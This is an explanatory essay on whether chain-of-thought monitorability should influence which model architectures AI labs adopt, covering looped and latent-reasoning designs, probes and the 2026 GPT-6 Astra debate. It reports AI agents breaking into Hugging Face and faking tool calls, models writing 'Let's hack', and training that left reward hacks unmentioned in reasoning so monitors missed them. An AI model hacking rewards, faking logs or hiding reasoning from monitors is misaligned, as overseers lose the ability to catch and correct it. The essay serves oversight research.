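# Should the tractability of safety research influence which model architectures AI labs adopt?

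## Model architectures and the ways people inspect them

An AI model's architecture is the fixed plan of what parts it has, how they connect, and what information passes between them. Engineers choose this plan before training the model, with performance and cost in mind. Their choice also affects how easily people can later check what the model is doing. Models with some architectures have to write out long stretches of reasoning in text that a person can read. Others can do more of that reasoning in internal numbers, from which current tools can recover only part of it. Researchers and AI companies disagree about how much this difference should matter when a lab chooses an architecture.

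### Architecture, training and deployment

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights. The architecture determines how many weights there are and which calculations use them, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, which gives high-scoring answers a reward and adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Two labs that use the same architecture but different data and rewards could produce models that behave quite differently.

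Which tools a model may use and who sees its output are deployment decisions, though they are easily mistaken for features of the architecture. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, points out that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' written reasoning from users since its o1 model. The text still exists and OpenAI's staff can read it, but if a model never wrote its reasoning down, no change of policy could recover it.

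Architecture and training both affect how much an outsider can learn from a model's chain of thought (CoT), the text it writes while working towards an answer. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tracked two rough indicators: how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. A lab can therefore keep a readable architecture and still lose readability in training, so researchers need to rule out training as the cause before blaming a model's opacity on its architecture.

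### One token through a transformer

The standard design is the transformer, which underlies nearly all frontier AI systems, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the input is "The capital of France is". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers.

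The vectors pass through a fixed stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector for "is" can pick up something about "capital" and "France". A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

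$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution from attention and $f_i^l$ the contribution from the feed-forward network. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions, which gives anyone studying the model an obvious place to look.

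After the last layer, a final calculation converts the vector for "is" into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token, most likely "Paris". A single run of the layers from input to output is called a forward pass.

Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. It cannot go from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model can take only a limited number of sequential steps in each pass. Generating tokens lets it take more, because each new token is added to the input for the next pass and carries a result from the last layer back to the first.

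In an example from Raschka, a model asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 might first try 5 and 5, write down that the product is 25, and then try 3 and 7. The chain of thought works as a scratch pad, because the failed attempt becomes part of the input and the next attempt can build on it.

Korbak and colleagues base their main safety argument on this mechanism. On a task that needs enough sequential steps, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so some of the reasoning must appear there. They call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so on tasks the model could finish silently. Necessity is stronger evidence because a propensity can fade with training. Neither guarantees that people will understand the text. Models tend to use words as humans do because they learned from human writing, but Korbak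 and colleagues accept that a model could give its tokens private meanings or write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

How much a model can compute between one readable token and the next depends on its architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation steps that doesn't pass through anything people can read.

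### Other designs

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in some or all layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an example with 28 layers and 64 experts per layer, where each token uses eight experts in each layer. The model has about 91 billion weights but uses about 11 billion of them per token. Information passes from one token to the next as it does in an ordinary transformer, so an overseer can still read the written reasoning. Someone with access to the model's internals can also record which experts the router chose, but cannot tell from that alone what an expert did.

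Models with a recurrent state carry numbers forward from one step to the next without turning them into text. A classic recurrent network takes in one token at a time and keeps a running internal summary of everything before it. Continuous latent chain of thought goes further by feeding the model's final vector back in as the next input, without writing a token. Reasoning done in these internal numbers is called latent reasoning. An overseer sees the input and the eventual output, but needs tools that can decode the numbers to read the reasoning in between, which may be long.

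Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, pass each token through the same layers several times before producing output. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, so it does about as much computation per token as a 44-layer model while storing the weights of 22. The recurrence is across layers, and the model need not carry any hidden state from token to token. A looped model can write a chain of thought like any other transformer, but the extra loops add computation before each token that does not appear in the text. Researchers can inspect some of this computation. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tracks the internal states of eight looped models from one loop to the next. Looping became publicly controversial in 2026, after a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used it.

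Diffusion language models produce many tokens in parallel and revise them over a series of steps. If each step yields a draft in ordinary tokens, an overseer can read the drafts, though they may not explain the output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a chain of thought often lays out an argument because it imitates written human reasoning, and that text diffusion may lose this quality. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency benefits of an ordinary chain of thought, but that different training or a different architecture could make later models much more opaque.

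An agent is a model inside a scaffold, ordinary software that supplies tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents. In the loop Raschka describes for an agent that operates a computer, the scaffold sends the model a task and a screenshot, the model returns a mouse or keyboard action, and the scaffold carries it out and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails. An overseer can log every exchange, even without access to the model's internals.

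*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats memory architectures as a separate source of oversight evidence. According to the report, current systems store memories and exchange messages as text, but future ones might store them as vectors. An agent that wrote vectors to a lasting memory, read them back and worked on them further could build up a long line of reasoning over many sessions without any legible intermediate steps.

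A planner with a world model separates prediction from choice. The world model is a learned component that predicts what will happen next, and the planner uses it to compare possible actions. A warehouse robot, for example, might predict the results of two grips on a box and choose the grip with the better score. An overseer can record the options, predictions and scores to see which alternatives the system rejected. A person can check a predicted camera image against what then happens, but a prediction in the form of internal numbers has to be decoded first. The world model is usually a neural network itself, and the record does not show why it made a particular prediction.

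### The evidence an overseer has

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. That evidence comes mainly from the system's written reasoning, actions and internal activity. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists messages between agents separately, but an overseer can read them much like a chain of thought as long as they are in plain language.

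A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The lab can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. The method relies on a misbehaving model writing down what it is doing, and Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models did so, with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one frontier AI agent to review both the actions and the reasoning text of another. However, innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence of good behavior if the model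 could have done the harmful part of its reasoning without writing it down.

Actions include the commands an agent runs, the files it changes and the messages it sends. Changing the architecture affects this evidence less than the other kinds, because any system has to act in order to affect the world. Taylor calls action-only monitoring a floor for oversight, useful where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Deleting a company's backups is easy to recognise, for example, but a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of new code is harder to judge because a log of the edit does not show whether the flaw was deliberate.

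A model's internal activity consists of the numbers, called activations, that it computes as it runs. Interpretability research tries to explain the model's behaviour from these activations. A probe, one of its simpler tools, is a small classifier trained to recognise a particular pattern in them. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies the behaviour and that the probes detect it in real time. This evidence does not depend on what the model writes, so it is the natural fallback if written reasoning disappears. Taylor reports that developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced techniques remain experimental and are not ready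 for broad safety-critical use.

### What it would mean for oversight to count

A safety affordance is a feature of an AI system's design that makes the system easier to inspect, monitor, correct or investigate. It is like a cleanout in a drainpipe, a capped opening through which a plumber can look for a blockage and clear it. A cleanout doesn't improve the flow of water and adds a little to the cost of the pipe, but it is much cheaper to include when the pipe is installed than to add under a concrete floor. A memory in plain text is one example of a safety affordance. Another is the transformer's need to write in order to reason at length, although this arose as a design limitation and not as a deliberate safety feature.

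Nanbeige's developers got better results by training their looped model from scratch than by converting an already trained transformer. If that holds more widely, a lab that wants to change its architecture late may have to repeat much of its most expensive work, which is a reason to raise oversight questions before training starts.

Should ease of oversight count when a lab decides which architecture to use for its most capable models? The decision covers models the lab keeps to itself as well as those it sells. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies' reports on architecture to include internal prototypes with near-frontier capabilities. One possible answer is that ease of oversight should not count at all, and that labs should pick the design that performs best and leave safety researchers to develop methods for it.

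If the tractability of safety research does count, it could be one factor among several. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an issue brief from an industry body, recommends that developers prefer, "all else equal", architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight. Under such a rule, a developer might turn down a small gain in capability that made the reasoning much harder to read, but could still accept a large enough gain. Korbak and colleagues similarly suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and explain the decision publicly if they deploy the model.

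The tractability of safety research could instead be a hard limit that excludes some designs however well they perform. For instance, a lab might refuse to train any frontier model that could reason beyond a set length without producing readable text. A limit is harder to abandon under commercial pressure, but it needs a measurable threshold, and it could rule out a design that later proved easy to inspect by other means. Weighing tractability against performance is less rigid, but the lab then has to estimate how much oversight it would lose with a design and how much performance would justify the loss, while it has a commercial interest in the answer.

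## The case for letting oversight count in the choice of architecture

The idea that people should choose models partly for how well they can understand them is older than today's language models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) defended a strong version of it for the models that courts, hospitals and lenders use.

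### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand, or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that lets people follow how it reaches a prediction.

A common compromise is to keep the black box and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. Even when the simpler model makes the same prediction, it may reach it in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to explain COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its model depended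 on race, so it concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern.

Rudin describes two cases that weaken the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better. She reports that three machine-learned rules about age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, on data from Broward County, Florida. When her team tried to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained more from using models it could read, which helped it find errors in the data.

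Rudin also argues that a prisoner might serve extra years because someone mistyped an entry in an overcomplicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Rudin therefore considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

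The claim that readable models lose little accuracy does not carry over to language models, as Rudin later accepted. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) limits it to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Two people with identical records may behave differently after release, so no model predicts perfectly and many different models do about equally well. Some of those are likely to be simple. Rudin classes language and image recognition as non-noisy problems, and acknowledges that enormously complex neural networks dominate both. A frontier lab therefore cannot assume that a readable design will be as accurate as an opaque one. Rudin's other two points still apply to frontier labs. An explanation produced afterwards may not reflect what the model did, and the people harmed by an opaque model are often not the people who chose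 it.

### What Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do

Every large transformer is a black box by Rudin's definition, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a model's chain of thought gives an incomplete picture of its reasoning. But on hard tasks the model uses that text as working memory, so the text is part of the computation rather than a separate explanation of it.

Their 2025 paper had 41 authors, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Four other experts endorsed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

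The paper lists new architectures among the threats to monitoring, since overseers would be unable to see latent reasoning even if training did not encourage the model to hide it. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* later that year, Korbak (2025) described readable reasoning as luck. A decade earlier, researchers had expected AI agents to think in high-dimensional vectors that nobody could read. Korbak called a move to such architectures "probably most worrying" of the four threats in the talk.

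The recommendations, which are milder than the warning, are that developers should build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents released with a model), and use the scores alongside other evidence when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Architecture is mentioned only as an example of such a decision, in the tentative suggestion that developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a novel design.

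In another of the paper's examples, directly supervising a model's reasoning would make the model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, and developers might reasonably accept that loss. The paper also warns that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could hinder better safety methods. It supports giving weight to oversight but does not propose an absolute rule.

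### The argument in six premises

Other advocates have added reasons to do with timing and incentives. Put together, the case rests on six premises:

1. Written reasoning gives overseers evidence about frontier models that they cannot get as well from actions or internal activity.
2. Labs could adopt architectures that let models do much more of their reasoning without writing it down.
3. No other method is ready to take over from reading the chain of thought.
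4. Changing course costs a lab least before it has trained a large model on a new design.
5. Once many labs have adopted a design, they will find it hard to go back.
6. Readable reasoning benefits people outside the lab that pays for it, so each lab will preserve too little of it.

If these hold, a lab that picks the best-performing design and leaves oversight for later will give up more than it should.

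**Evidence from written reasoning.** The most concrete recent support for the first premise comes from an incident in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, led the investigation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes Greenblatt as writing that a lack of chain-of-thought transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation". The transcripts helped investigators reconstruct the break-in but had not prevented it. A readable design is useful only if somebody reads the output, and Korbak, by then at OpenAI, said in an exchange quoted in the comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent...* that the company had mistakenly relied on its sandboxing and had begun to monitor such runs only afterwards.

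**Chain-of-thought monitoring has no replacement yet.** Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that turning interpretability into a practical way to oversee agents would take further research breakthroughs. Activation probes already work in some settings, but Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, point out that a probe can find only what its developers trained it to find. Evidence that probes reliably catch unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour would count heavily against the third premise. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" predicted in September 2026 that monitors based on interpretability would overtake chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt replied that this could happen just because the chain of thought lost nearly all its value, which would offer little reassurance. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation argued more generally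 that the fact that safeguards will eventually break is "not a good reason to break them preemptively" while they are still useful and have no long-term replacement.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes that a company loses less by dropping a poorly monitorable architecture early in research and development, before any product depends on it. Some safety features may also have to be built in from the start. Watts and Sokol propose confining dangerous capabilities, such as virology, to labelled parts of a model, so that a monitor can see when the model uses them. A lab would sort its training data by capability and steer each kind towards the matching part during training. Watts and Sokol find little sign that labs have invested nearly as much in monitoring through architecture as in other methods, and infer that moderate spending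 could bring a large return. The size of that return is a guess, because their own design is still a proposal.

Looped models complicate this premise because the decision that matters most for oversight may come after training. A lab can train a model mostly with a few loops and raise the number later. Huginn, a small research model, used 64 loops effectively in tests, although it had rarely been trained with that many. Unless a lab decides at the design stage not to build the loop, limiting its use requires restraint for as long as the model is in service.

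The safety researcher Alex Mallen argues that agents might come to communicate in latent form because it is more efficient, and that companies would then face a huge cost in returning to models that think in natural language. By then, their other systems would depend on the faster agents. Redwood Research raises the possibility that an ordinary transformer trained on the outputs of a latent-reasoning model could inherit some of its dangers, in which case returning to the old architecture would not fully solve the problem.

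No lab has publicly moved a frontier model to full latent reasoning, let alone moved one back, so the claim that the move would be hard to reverse is a forecast. Even so, wrongly waiting is less risky than wrongly adopting the design, because a lab that waits can still adopt it later, whereas switching back may be too expensive.

**Who benefits.** Suppose that keeping reasoning readable costs a lab $c$ in lost performance, and that readable reasoning is worth $b$ to the lab and $e$ to everyone else. The lab will keep it only if $b > c$, though it is worth keeping whenever $b + e > c$. When

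$$b < c < b + e$$

the lab gives up something worth more than it costs. The Hugging Face investigation shows what $e$ can include: OpenAI's models produced the transcripts, but the victim, other labs and the public all had reason to want to know what had happened. Rudin's example of the prisoner and the software company has the same structure.

However, the lab itself may benefit substantially from readable reasoning. Engineers can debug a model more easily if they can read its reasoning, and Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, expects monitorability and control to become a major bottleneck for responsible AI development quite soon. The more a lab needs readable reasoning for its own purposes, the less readability it will give up when there is no outside pressure to keep it.

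### Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Nanda in 2026

After the report in early September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra used looping, several researchers applied these arguments to a real product. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that people on both sides had co-written the 2025 paper. Its authors included Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Neel Nanda, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

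Greenblatt wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The press report suggested that OpenAI had limited the recurrence. Greenblatt accepted that such a model would still depend on written reasoning, though less than before. He was more worried about the natural next step, in which a lab scales up the hidden part until the model reasons almost entirely in latent space.

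Greenblatt illustrated the danger with the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents had faked tool calls, the logged requests that a model sends to other software. If those agents had been able to reason at length without writing, they could have invented an elaborate false account of events, and neither their reasoning nor the earlier log entries would have revealed it. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that, after Astra's release, Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". This is evidence that Astra does more reasoning without text, but it does not show that the architecture was the cause.

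Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, was "extremely concerned", mainly that pushing the technique further would let OpenAI massively increase the recurrence and destroy chain-of-thought monitorability.

Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability" and said losing it would be a major tragedy. Nanda was answering people who thought interpretability would make up for the loss, and the remark has some weight because Nanda is a leading figure in that field. Nanda was "not too worried" about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, roughly the upper limit Pachocki had given for OpenAI's current models, but said the risk of a "slippery slope" to a large number of loops seemed "super bad".

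These are expert judgements, and only Greenblatt, in his account of the investigation, reports having used the evidence at stake. All three experts were more worried about where the technique might lead than about a small amount of looping.

### A weight, a cap or a prohibition

Someone who accepts the general case can still choose a stricter or milder rule. The mildest gives oversight some weight in the decision. This rule is justified if written reasoning is useful, some designs would reduce it, and labs would otherwise undervalue it. It would still hold if interpretability partly replaced written reasoning, since labs could reduce the weight as interpretability improved.

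A cap limits how much a model may compute between one readable token and the next, whatever its design. Nanda's position fits a cap better than a ban on looping. A cap needs two premises beyond the six: that someone can measure the unread computation, and that the risk rises enough beyond some level to justify a line there. The second is much harder to establish. The guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent...* is that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to devise a robust way of faking tool calls, but that ten or twenty times might be enough. A cap also relies more heavily on the claims that adoption is hard to reverse and that labs bear only part of the consequences. If a lab could easily undo its mistakes and bore all of their consequences, there would be less reason to restrict its choices.

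A ban rules out a type of design even for labs that would use it sparingly. Its supporters have to show that even light use is dangerous or leads predictably to heavy use, and that no foreseeable tool would make the design safe to inspect. This is difficult to show for looped transformers, because running 32 layers twice need not be harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. The case for a ban is stronger for models that carry vectors forward through a whole task, because their unread reasoning can grow with the length of the task. Korbak, who in a 2025 paper had asked developers only to consider the question, wrote in September 2026 of wanting frontier labs to commit to never training a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at frontier scale.

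### Is "readable" too vague to guide design?

Rudin's critics raised this problem before anyone applied it to language models. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and argues that a widely accepted one is unlikely because the idea is subjective. Rudin agrees that no single definition could serve every field. Engineers need a more specific requirement than "readable" to design a model.

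Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* avoids much of this difficulty by using criteria based on what passes through a given point in the computation, rather than whether a person would understand it. The point counts as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must first have learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. The lab must not have added new symbols or vectors to the possible outputs. The lab also must not have altered the model so that familiar tokens encode something else, such as the model's own activations. A plain-text memory meets these conditions, but a design that feeds its final vector back in as the next input does not, and neither does one that blends several candidate tokens into a single input. An engineer can check all three conditions from the architecture and the training plan before training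 begins.

Because the criteria are this precise, a model would still pass if ordinary reinforcement learning had made its chain of thought illegible. Redwood Research accepts this limitation and wants companies to test monitorability separately. The criteria can therefore identify a design with no channel for readable reasoning, but they cannot guarantee that overseers will learn anything from the channel when it exists.

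Extra loops add depth much as extra layers do, so there is no natural boundary between looping a model and making it bigger. No definition of "readable" removes this vagueness, so whoever sets a cap will have to choose the number partly by judgement.

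## The case for choosing on performance and adapting safety research afterwards

Some researchers think a lab should build the design that performs best and leave its safety researchers to work out how to oversee it. Hardly anyone defends this without qualification. The most serious arguments for it come from people who want oversight but doubt that readable text will provide it. Several of those arguments support only a weaker claim.

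### Is readable reasoning too brittle to rely on?

In September 2026, during the argument over GPT-6 Astra, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that the chain of thought is too fragile to rely on permanently and called it "an unacceptable backstop" for long-term safety. Achiam thought the effort to protect it had been worthwhile, but said labs should not make legible reasoning a principle, because strategies that depend on it will eventually fail.

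There is good evidence that monitoring models through their written reasoning is fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports a worry across the industry that changes in training procedure, new data sources and even continued scaling of existing methods could undermine it. A lab can't avoid the risk from scaling by keeping its old architecture. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in UK AISI's pre-deployment tests, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated. If this kind of monitoring is going to fail anyway, a lab that turns down a better architecture to protect it gives up performance for a safeguard it will soon lose.

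Shavit first replied that eventual failure is no reason to break a useful safeguard early. Achiam answered that coordinating everyone around something this brittle was about the worst strategy imaginable. Shavit then pointed to a body of research, much of it from OpenAI, on how to measure the technique and how far to rely on it.

That literature answers only part of the objection, because a test measures how well monitors catch the misbehaviour that researchers thought to set up in their current model, and the next model may be different. Brittleness shortens the time for which readable reasoning will be useful, and so reduces how much performance a lab should give up to keep it. But it doesn't establish Achiam's conclusion that architecture should follow performance, because two more useful years could still be worth a great deal if labs spend them deploying agents they don't fully trust.

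Achiam's argument about dependence is stronger. A lab with one monitor that works has less reason to fund others, and may have nothing ready when the first one fails. The obvious remedy is to fund the others, and readable reasoning also helps researchers develop them, because someone building a tool to interpret activations can compare its output with what the model wrote. A lab that moves to an opaque design loses that check and will find it harder to tell whether the new tool works.

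### Protecting monitorability instead of text

OpenAI's roon agreed with Achiam but thinks labs should protect monitorability, by whatever means. roon called the chain of thought "at best an epiphenomenon of current training methods", a by-product that will break one day, though not yet. roon expects monitorability to come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the calculations a network performs. roon predicted that interpretability would overtake chain-of-thought monitors within a year, meaning that it would be at least as good in every respect and better in some. roon also sees no clear way to separate latent reasoning from what models already do, because every forward pass contains computation that nobody reads, and that computation gets significantly better every few months. roon added that this was not the position of OpenAI's alignment team.

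roon is right about the target. A rule that demanded text would exclude a design that people could inspect better by other means, and it would admit a model whose text had become worthless. But a lab that treated monitorability as the thing to preserve would have to test each candidate architecture for it and reject the ones that failed. Oversight would still count in the choice, only with a different measuring instrument. roon's view supports choosing on performance alone only if good tools arrive in time for whichever design wins.

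Greenblatt does not expect strong, working mechanistic interpretability within a year, and finds it "spooky" to depend on AI systems to decode other AI systems' activations, as natural language autoencoders do when they put activations into words. An overseer then has to trust the decoder as well as the model. Greenblatt accepts that the chain of thought has limitations, but argues that models need to use it and that it is more or less in natural language. A regulator outside the lab can also read a transcript of what an agent wrote, but would have to trust a decoder's translation.

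Because roon's forecast has a date, it can be tested. In September 2027, somebody could run chain-of-thought monitors and interpretability monitors on the same cases of misbehaviour, at the same rate of false alarms, and include some kinds of misbehaviour that the interpretability tool's developers had not prepared for. To meet Greenblatt's worry about a win by default, the baseline should be how well chain-of-thought monitors performed in 2026. Charles Foster, another participant in the exchange, concluded that people who want to rely on a model's internals need to develop interpretability methods, prove that they work and scale them up. A lab that adopts an opaque design before then is betting that the forecast is right.

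### Training can spoil readable text in any design

Korbak names four threats to readable reasoning, and only the shift to latent reasoning is architectural. The other three are drift away from legible English, training that directly targets the reasoning text, and training on other things that changes the text indirectly. If training causes most of the loss of readability, a lab that gives up performance for a readable architecture may be protecting itself against a smaller threat.

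In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run did not feed into any production model. During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

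Suppose that hacks rose in line with those features, from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. About 11 of the 100 would have been silent at the start, and about 46 of the 126 at the end. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking, even though silent hacks had roughly quadrupled.

The architecture stayed the same throughout the run, so it can't explain the change. In a comparable run that Google examined, the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. We can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

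Other experiments suggest the same conclusion. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes earlier OpenAI work in which training rewarded a model for hacking but punished it for reasoning openly about the hack. The model learned to hack in ways that its monitor didn't catch.

Training pressure can make a model's reasoning misleading even when that pressure isn't aimed at hacking. The experiments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models and, in some runs, a KL penalty, a standard way to discourage a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. With the penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. This is plausibly because the original model would have written honest-sounding text, so the penalty didn't discourage it.

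These results make it harder to trust a model's reasoning just because it reads well. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research argues that messy, jargon-filled reasoning can be a better sign than clean prose, because the mess suggests that training has not put much pressure on the text. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. Nobody has publicly traced that difference to architecture. OpenAI attributes most of GPT-6 Astra's lost monitorability to greater capability rather than its design.

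So a readable architecture is not enough. A lab with a limited safety budget might do best to start by keeping its training process away from the reasoning text, which may reduce performance only slightly. This doesn't show that architecture matters less in general, because labs have so far made only modest architectural changes to frontier models, and the comparison is therefore between bad training and mild redesign. A design that did all its reasoning in vectors would remove the text. Google could measure silent hacking because it had written reasoning to compare with the solutions, and it had a simple fix, hiding the reasoning from the penalty. Neither the measurement nor the fix would have been possible in a model that didn't write down its reasoning.

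### Working on the systems that labs build

Another argument is that safety research is meant to protect people, and a method that works only on an architecture nobody uses can't do that. On this view, researchers should work on whichever architecture performs best.

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*. Christiano argued that people might build artificial general intelligence by scaling up existing techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and called the result prosaic AGI. Some alignment research at the time looked for theoretical foundations that would apply to systems nobody yet knew how to build. Christiano thought the prosaic case deserved more attention because AGI built from known techniques might come soon, leaving less time to prepare, and because researchers could already run experiments on those techniques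 instead of speculating about unknown ones.

Events since then have supported this view. Labs did scale up neural networks, and much of today's practical safety work grew out of studying them. Chain-of-thought monitoring is an example of adapting afterwards, because nobody chose the transformer to make AI easier to oversee. A safety researcher who insisted in 2016 on an architecture designed to be easy to understand would probably have spent the next decade on systems that no frontier lab wanted.

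But Christiano's advice was about how researchers should spend their time when other people choose the technology. He did not advise the people who make that choice to ignore safety. The distinction mattered little in 2016, when alignment researchers had almost no say in what labs built. Some of them now work inside the labs, and Pachocki, who helps run one, co-wrote the 2025 request to developers. Someone in that position has a say in the architecture, so it would be a mistake to treat it as fixed. Christiano's view also leaves room for refusing a design, since he allowed that prosaic AGI might prove very hard to align and thought that a clear understanding of why would help people coordinate to avoid building it.

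A related argument is that a lab accepting a weaker model for the sake of oversight may lose customers, then the money for computing power, and eventually its influence on how the industry and governments treat AI. Its safety researchers would also lose access to the most capable models, where new problems may appear first. Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* uses similar reasoning to explain why a company worried about AI should build frontier models. If a less careful lab takes the lead, choosing the weaker model could leave the world worse off.

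This argument counts against any safety measure that makes a lab's models less competitive. To guide a decision about architecture, it needs an estimate of how large a handicap would make the lab lose its influence. A model that is 2% worse on coding tasks may lose few customers, while one that costs three times as much to run could lose most of them. The argument also needs an account of what the lab would use its influence for. A lab that adopts an opaque design to stay ahead, hoping to persuade its rivals later to keep their models' reasoning readable, will be asking them to refrain from something it has just done. The strength of the competitive pressure, and whether labs could reduce it together, depend on what rivals can see of each other's designs.

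### Could latent reasoning be better for safety?

Another argument is that reasoning in vectors might be an improvement over reasoning in text. Training rewards a model for answers that people like and automated graders score highly. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so this training can also make the reasoning more pleasing, even when nobody grades it. Reasoning in vectors would look nothing like the output, so the habits a model learned for writing answers might carry over less.

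The vectors might also be easier to decode than badly degraded text. A single vector could hold a whole step of thought, whereas the meaning of a garbled passage is spread over many tokens that depend on one another. One proponent who made this argument thought its main point was about 80% likely to be false. The argument still deserves testing, because Google's accident showed that the pressure on text is real.

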